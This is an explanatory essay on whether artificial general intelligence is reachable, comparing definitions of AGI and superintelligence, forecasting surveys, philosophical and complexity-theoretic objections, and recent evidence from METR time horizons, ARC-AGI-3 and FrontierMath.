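# Whether artificial general intelligence is reachable, and how it could lead to superintelligence

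## What do AGI and superintelligence mean, and what would make AGI "reachable"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that performs about as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Both differ from narrow AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist but does nothing else.

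Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001, according to *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper. Building AGI has since become the declared goal of companies such as OpenAI, but researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already exists and 3.9% said nobody can build it.

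### The chain of claims

Arguments that AGI could lead to disaster usually rest on four claims:

1. Machines can match human general intelligence.
2. People will build such machines.
3. Machines far beyond any human group will follow.
4. Those machines could cause an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Each claim assumes the earlier ones, but a reader need not accept or reject them all together. For example, in an older piece for the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that nobody could know whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, but he expected the step from there to superintelligence to be much quicker.

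Other people disagree with a later step in the argument. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress might level off near human ability, though they think this unlikely once many AI systems work together. They also take seriously a view they credit to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AGI may prove a "normal technology" whose effects are no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Someone with that view can accept that AGI is coming and still expect no catastrophe from it.

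Researchers also disagree about whether ASI would lead to catastrophe. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it with current methods and understanding. His warning is conditional, so it doesn't commit him to a view about when, or whether, anyone will build such a system. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger.

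Stopping short of AGI would not make AI safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) identifies three abilities that would be dangerous even without full generality: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and autonomous AI research. It argues that a system could have all three and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

### What counts as AGI

An imagined system helps show how far the definitions diverge. It runs in a data centre and has no body. It does nearly every kind of desk work about as well as the average person who does it for a living. It drafts a lease like an average solicitor, keeps books like an average accountant, and learns to use unfamiliar software in an afternoon. Anyone can hire it for three times what a human would charge.

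Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They deliberately leave the threshold loose because they see intelligence as a continuum. Their theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. They require only that AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) be well apart on that scale.

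Morris and colleagues define several levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. They rate a system's performance and generality separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than every human. To be rated at a given level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. It must also be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't need to have a body or be deployed.

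The imagined system is a Competent AGI on this ladder. Genewein and colleagues equate their own definition of AGI with that level, but the two match only loosely. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing leaves out people who are not fluent in English. Similarly, the median adult cannot write a working program, but a system's programming is compared with that of the median adult who programs. A system could therefore match the typical person on most tasks and still fall short of Competent.

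AI Impacts, a group that polls AI researchers, sets a much higher bar. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. The imagined system doesn't meet this definition because it is only average, it costs too much, and "every task" presumably includes physical work such as plumbing.

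The same survey also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The imagined system falls short of this milestone too, for the same reasons. As defined, the two milestones nearly coincide, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, yet researchers place them decades apart. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives the latest round's estimates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. Some respondents may not have considered physical work until they thought about occupations, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite instructions not to.

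Surveys define HLMI differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) already used the every-task wording, but *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) defined HLMI as machines that perform human professions "at least as well as a typical human". The second definition is easier to meet, so respondents who give an earlier date under it are not necessarily more optimistic.

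Another definition comes from a standing panel of forecasters with strong track records and AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against 2025 performance, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead sets the bar at beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which sounds harder. The imagined system meets the conditions on price and availability but not the one on skill.

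| Definition | Whom the machine must match or beat | Range of work | Cost and availability | Imagined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Median human | Most cognitive tasks | No condition | Passes |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | No condition | Passes |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at up to five times human cost | Fails |
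| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than humans; feasibility is enough | Fails |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than humans; feasibility is enough | Fails |

These definitions do not fall into a simple order of difficulty. If the imagined system's skill rose above the 90th percentile everywhere but its price stayed the same, it would count as AGI for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel but still fail to qualify as HLMI. Now suppose that a large fleet of cheap special-purpose machines covered every job, with each machine better than people at one job and unable to do any other. The fleet would seem to satisfy the wording of HLMI, which refers to "machines" in the plural, even though no single machine in it would be general.

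AGI is even harder to define because real systems have uneven abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry", and concludes that AGI has no clear finish line. That seems right in the sense that AGI's arrival would have no precise date. Unevenness is less of a problem for definitions that require only "most" tasks, although Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as "most", beyond expecting it to be very high and below 100%. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a score instead of a threshold, with ten cognitive components worth 10% each. One drawback is that a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem by asking when more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists.

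### What counts as superintelligence

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. He left open how anyone might make one. He compares superintelligence with individual humans, as do Morris and colleagues, whose highest level is a general system that outperforms 100% of humans.

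Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that would reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years, about the effort of an entire specialised research field. The system would also have to finish at least ten times faster, within a year.

Freezing the technology at 2010 keeps the "better than humans" standard from rising as people's tools improve. Without a cutoff, a group of humans could, in the extreme case, match any ASI by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They set it aside, partly because it may be a much higher bar, and partly because people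 would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

The step from AGI to ASI depends on whether ASI is compared with individuals or organisations. A single mind that clearly surpassed the best physicist, the best lawyer and the best diplomat would meet Bostrom's definition. Running as one copy, it might well be outperformed by 20,000 physicists given a decade. But Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of millions of cooperating instances, so a system could also meet their definition through numbers and coordination.

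### Three questions inside "reachable"

Calling AGI "reachable" can mean that it is possible in principle, with no law of nature or mathematics forbidding it. Mathematics does rule out some intelligent machines, such as AIXI, an idealised agent that would earn the best possible Legg-Hutter score. AIXI is incomputable, so real systems can only approximate it. This result does not settle whether a machine could match a human.

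Whether AGI is physically possible is a separate question from whether people can build it with resources and methods they can obtain. A crewed ship to another star breaks no known law of physics, but nobody has the means to build one. For practical reachability, Grace and colleagues offer a definition that applies to individual tasks. They count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to.

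Another question is whether people will build AGI by a given date if nothing stops them. The HLMI question is close to this, although strictly it concerns when HLMI becomes feasible, which could be before anybody builds it. Respondents had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A world war would presumably break that assumption, but it is less clear whether a treaty against AGI would. Such survey dates therefore need adjusting before they can be used as forecasts for a world in which wars and treaties happen.

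Disputes about AGI often mix these questions up. According to Playtech, 52.4% of researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, compared with the 3.9% who thought it could not be built. The larger group's doubts about today's methods affect when AGI might arrive, but don't imply that machines can never achieve it. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the share who think a breakthrough is needed rises to 69.6% for ASI, so at least some respondents judge the two steps differently.

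### Conditional probabilities and medians

Doubts about one link of the chain and confidence about the next fit together through conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another occurs. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. AGI arrives before 2100 in 80 of them, and ASI follows in 40 of those 80. Then

P(ASI given AGI) = P(AGI and ASI) ÷ P(AGI) = 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.50.

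A more sceptical forecaster might expect AGI in only 10 of 100 possible futures, and ASI in 9 of those 10. She would then give ASI a 90% probability if AGI is reached, but a 9% probability overall.

The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A conditional median misleads when it is reported without its condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the median without the condition falls between 2050 and 2065. This is a rough reconstruction, because the median answers to separate questions may come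 from different experts.

"Median" can also describe a group's answers. If five experts answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2080 and 2200, the median is 2045, while the average is 2078 because one answer is so late. Grace and colleagues instead fit a probability curve to each respondent's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives it 20%, the average is 55%, so the combined date falls before 2050 even though the second researcher thinks HLMI is unlikely by then.

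## Is there any reason in principle why a machine could not match human intelligence?

The main reason to think a machine could match human intelligence is that the human brain produces it, and the brain appears to be a physical system. If a computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as needed, it can do what the brain does.

One objection is that the brain is not purely physical. The philosopher David Chalmers takes this seriously in *The Singularity* (2010) because he has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical. But the objection succeeds only if something non-physical changes what the brain does and no machine could reproduce its effect. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, although he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

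In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed the best-known form of the claim about computation, which is that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He showed that ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the principle remains a conjecture about physics.

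However, matching human intelligence may take much less than a perfect simulation of the brain. Software can reproduce an old pocket calculator without modelling the electrons in its circuits, because only the pattern of its switches affects the answers. Nobody knows how much of the brain's physical detail affects thought.

### Emulation and evolution

Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI will arrive, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. One starts from brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a brain's approximate patterns of behaviour:

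1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers calls the brain a machine in the sense that, like any other organ, it is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully. His argument is most likely to fail at the claim that people will be able to emulate the brain. He supports this claim by noting that science keeps getting better at simulating biological systems and that no limit is in sight. That is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't show how much computation an emulation would need or when one could be built. Emulating the brain neuron by neuron would take far less computation than tracking its particles, which Landgrebe and Smith estimate at roughly 10²⁶.

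By "before long", Chalmers means within centuries, and his conclusion holds only if no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention intervenes. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so he put little weight on forecasts based on faster hardware.

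His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck.

Evolution may have produced human intelligence only by luck, and this is hard to rule out. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one habitable planet in a trillion. Its inhabitants would still look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, because no one exists on the other planets to observe the failures. Evolution's success on Earth therefore shows that a mindless process can produce intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of how many attempts that takes. Evolution also searched for billions of years across vast populations. Human engineers have foresight, but it is unclear how much of that search foresight can replace.

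Both arguments make a good case that AGI is reachable in principle, but they are weaker evidence that people can afford to build it. Objectors need to give a reason why a machine could not have the brain's abilities. A limit on machine intelligence would be such a reason only if it were below the human level, and the theoretical endpoint that Genewein and colleagues describe is beyond even superintelligence.

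### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel shows that human minds are more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar view.

The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. For any such system F that is powerful enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means G is true. Lucas reasons that a human can see that G is true. Since the same construction works for any program that proves theorems, he concludes that no such program can equal the human mind.

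The usual reply is that the human hasn't outdone F. Gödel's reasoning establishes that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To assert G itself, a person must know that F is consistent. Nobody could be confident of that for a program as complicated as a human mind. People also hold contradictory beliefs, and the theorem places no limit on what an inconsistent system can prove.

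Even if Lucas were right, his argument would have little bearing on AGI as most people define it. A system can match the typical person at most cognitive tasks without recognising that its own Gödel sentence is true, since the typical person could not write that sentence down or assess it either.

Chalmers adds that an artificial mind need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose himself thinks the brain is a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can capture. If he is right, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.

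### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching symbols and sends back answers that a native speaker would find natural. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand any of the conversation, and that a computer running a program is in the same position.

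Philosophers have disputed this ever since. One common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the man, rules and notes together might understand Chinese even though he does not.

Whether AGI is reachable doesn't depend on who wins that dispute. Searle starts with a room that answers as well as a native speaker, so he assumes human-level performance and asks what it lacks. Ned Block argued similarly in 1981 that a system could behave just like an intelligent being without being intelligent. Chalmers avoids both arguments by defining intelligence purely in terms of behaviour. He points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

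Searle also did not think that only a soul could explain the mind. William Rapaport notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Searle described human bodies and brains as machines. Searle argued against the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind.

### Dreyfus and tacit skill

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, objected in 1972 to the way researchers were then trying to build AI, which was to write down facts and rules for a computer to follow. He argued that much human skill is tacit, meaning that people have it without being able to put it into words. A cyclist stays upright without consulting rules about balance, and a dinner guest can tell that a joke would be a mistake without running through a list of reasons.

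This was a serious objection to rule-based AI, but it is much less serious for neural networks, which adjust millions or billions of numerical settings in response to examples, without anyone having to state the rules. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus's view is compatible with the brain being a mechanical system of this kind.

In a newer version of the worry, Landgrebe and Smith argue that practical intelligence works unconsciously and that nobody could ever collect suitable data to train a machine in it. That may be true of written records, but a robot that drops a cup and tries again produces data about grasping that no person had to put into words. It is unclear whether such data could ever cover the full range of human skill, but tacit knowledge as such doesn't seem out of reach.

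### Complex systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is that no machine will ever achieve AGI, because computers can run only mathematical models and nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence.

Their argument relies on the concept of a non-ergodic process, in which the average over many cases at one time differs from the average along one case over time. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Across a large crowd of players, average wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90. Over many rounds, a typical player loses about 5% a round, so the crowd's average is a very poor guide to a single player's future.

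The gamble's rules are simple enough to write down, but Landgrebe and Smith think that the brain and its surroundings are non-ergodic in a way that no equations capture. This matters for machine learning because training reduces a system's average error on past examples. A system with low error in training can be expected to have low error in use only if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. If human life keeps producing situations unlike those of the past, that condition always fails.

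They also answer the argument from the brain. They are materialists and accept that their view allows for simulating a brain in principle. But a simulation would need the right equations, the starting state of all the brain's particles, and a description of the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has these, and they think nobody ever will. In the terms used here, they claim that AGI is permanently unreachable in practice.

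Rapaport, a computer scientist, replied in 2023 to the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first set out their case. He argued that they had shown at most that no known mathematics can model such systems. To show that no mathematics could, they would need a proof, which they do not offer, like the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem).

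Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs such an accurate model. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers don't meet that standard, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. People get by with a partial and often mistaken picture of the world, so a machine might too.

It seems that a simulated brain could work as a mind even if it failed to predict what the original brain would do. Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one of the many paths open to that brain. But an emulated accountant whose thoughts diverged from the real accountant's within seconds could still keep the books, even though it would be useless for predicting her day.

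Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond well to new situations without preparation. If a physical organ can do that in a non-ergodic world, they need a further reason why no artificial device could. Their argument about changing distributions is stronger against a system that learns only once, from a fixed body of data.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

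Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most precise objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, in which case a program with human-like behaviour exists. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

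Their proof uses a branch of mathematics that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. If a method takes n³ steps, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same problem takes about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

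A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

**The problem.** Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a human might do in it, b. She must find a program, A, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance would make it:

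P(A(s) is human-like) ≥ (number of human-like behaviours ÷ number of possible behaviours) + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, a program that succeeded 26% of the time would pass. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

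Most of the assumptions make her job easier than a real engineer's. Her data contain no errors or bias, she may use any learning method anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is certain to exist. The authors argue that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be intractable in the real world.

The proof connects her task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples that each pair a string of n zeros and ones with a final digit, also zero or one. Either some short, efficient program predicts the final digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. An earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the puzzle is intractable.

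Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a tractable learning method. A solver could feed it the puzzle's examples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If none did, the solver could conclude with high confidence that no perfect program exists. Her method would therefore make an intractable puzzle tractable, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she cannot have such a method.

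They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole.

### What NP-hardness rules out

An NP-hardness result concerns the worst case. If the usual belief about NP-hard problems is right, no efficient method solves every instance of the problem, but some instances, or even whole families of them, may still be easy. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to "true" or "false" is NP-hard in general, but it can be done efficiently if the formula consists of clauses with at most two variables each.

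Neural networks are another example. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output can fit a set of examples. Engineers still routinely train far larger networks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) sensibly concludes that even if good settings for a network exist, there is no guarantee that anyone can find them, but that the theorem doesn't make every practical case hard.

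Many NP-hard problems also become manageable if a rough answer is enough. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem rules that out here, because it covers even programs that barely beat chance. The remaining possibility is that human behaviour is one of the easier cases.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof overlooks this. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well but fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the contradiction would not arise.

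To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those pictures is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. The same reasoning would apply to sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 255, which is trivial.

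Human behaviour has much structure that a learner can exploit. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. The distributions that learners are known to fail on include the outputs of cryptographic functions, which cryptographers design to hide any usable pattern. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, draws a similar contrast, observing that AI and other advances are delivering most of the benefits people once expected from a fast method for NP-hard problems, while codes remain unbroken.

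Guerzhoy sees several difficulties in repairing the proof. Anyone attempting it would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning system better at some patterns than others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because of the way they are wired.

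Another possible repair starts from the fact that people can carry out algorithms, some of which may be impossible to learn from their inputs and outputs alone. But people have little working memory, so they usually write down the intermediate steps, and data that included those steps might make the algorithms much easier to learn.

Guerzhoy's criticism looks decisive against the theorem as a proof that AGI is infeasible, but, as he says, it doesn't show that AGI is feasible. Human behaviour may still be hard to learn, or the right inductive biases may exist but nobody may ever find them.

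Children offer some evidence here, since they learn human behaviour from limited experience in under twenty years. A defender of van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children start with a brain that evolved over a very long time, and that finding an equally good starting point is the hard part. That worry is reasonable, but nobody has measured how difficult the search would be, and the theorem doesn't settle the question.

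### Performance or understanding?

The objections would have very different consequences if they were sound:

| Objection | What it would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dualism | Human-level performance without the non-physical ingredient | Machines that have the ingredient, if people can create it |
| Lucas and Penrose | An algorithm that matches human mathematical insight | Non-algorithmic machines, and human-level performance at most other tasks |
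| Searle and Block | Inferring a mind from the right program or the right behaviour | Human-level performance at every task |
| Dreyfus | Human-level skill from explicit rules | Systems that learn without explicit rules |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Human-level general performance by any machine people could build | Narrow AI, and simulation of a brain in principle |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Any feasible way to learn human-like behaviour from examples | Human-like programs in principle, and methods that copy the brain's structure instead of learning from behaviour |

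Whether a machine understands or feels anything matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but much less for whether it could do a scientist's work or carry out a cyberattack.

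## What do today's systems show about whether AGI can be built?

If AGI is possible in principle, the best evidence on whether people can build it comes from existing systems. The most capable of these grew out of large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained on tasks with feedback. Developers often run them as agents, which can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor and take many steps without help. By late 2026 such agents could finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a week, but they still did poorly at work that depends on judgement.

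### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

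To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

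where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1. The model would then have an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a one-in-three chance with a 24-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task would have to be only about seven minutes long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

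In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) warns against taking that number literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few hard tasks left to tell the best models apart, and the human completion times for many of the longest tasks were estimated, not measured. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

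METR's new measurements, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

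The doubling time looks more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR treats the human times as exact and ignores failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) relaxes both assumptions, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks. If they did, that could also change the doubling time.

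A tenfold increase in the time horizon isn't equally hard at every length, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't account for recent growth, because o3's horizon was already well above that range.

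METR rejects the reading of its chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share it as one. The chart's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied similar methods to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

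### Learning unfamiliar games

A model could do well on METR's tasks because it had practised similar ones in training. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, from the ARC Prize foundation, tests how well a system copes with something new. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it.

ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level. This median excludes people who failed, so it is a slightly tougher standard than a typical person's performance.

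Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two sets of conditions used different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

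Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are useful for answering different questions about Astra. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. With OpenAI's harness, it scored above 96% at every setting. Astra evidently had the ability to solve nearly all the games, but often failed to do so when it had to decide for itself what to write down.

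ARC Prize also found that, with OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that a machine can learn some unfamiliar things as efficiently as people do. However, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, which makes them less messy than a problem like working out which of two managers to listen to in a new job.

### Research mathematics

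FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest problems, in Tier 4, are at research level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI says Astra scored 98%, although Epoch has corrected many of the problems since the launch. Epoch has declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models.

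Models can also solve problems that nobody had solved before. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with settling the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old question about networks.

Very few people could do any of this, so it seems hard to argue that today's models are far below humans at reasoning in general. But each FrontierMath problem is precisely stated, and its author already knows that it has an answer. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth years of work, and the test doesn't measure how well a model would choose. A perfect score also wouldn't show whether the model could negotiate a contract or run a classroom.

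### Why high scores may not carry over to ordinary work

All three tests have answers that a computer can check, and AI companies find it easiest to train models on such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training adjusts it to favour whatever scored well. This works well for code and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

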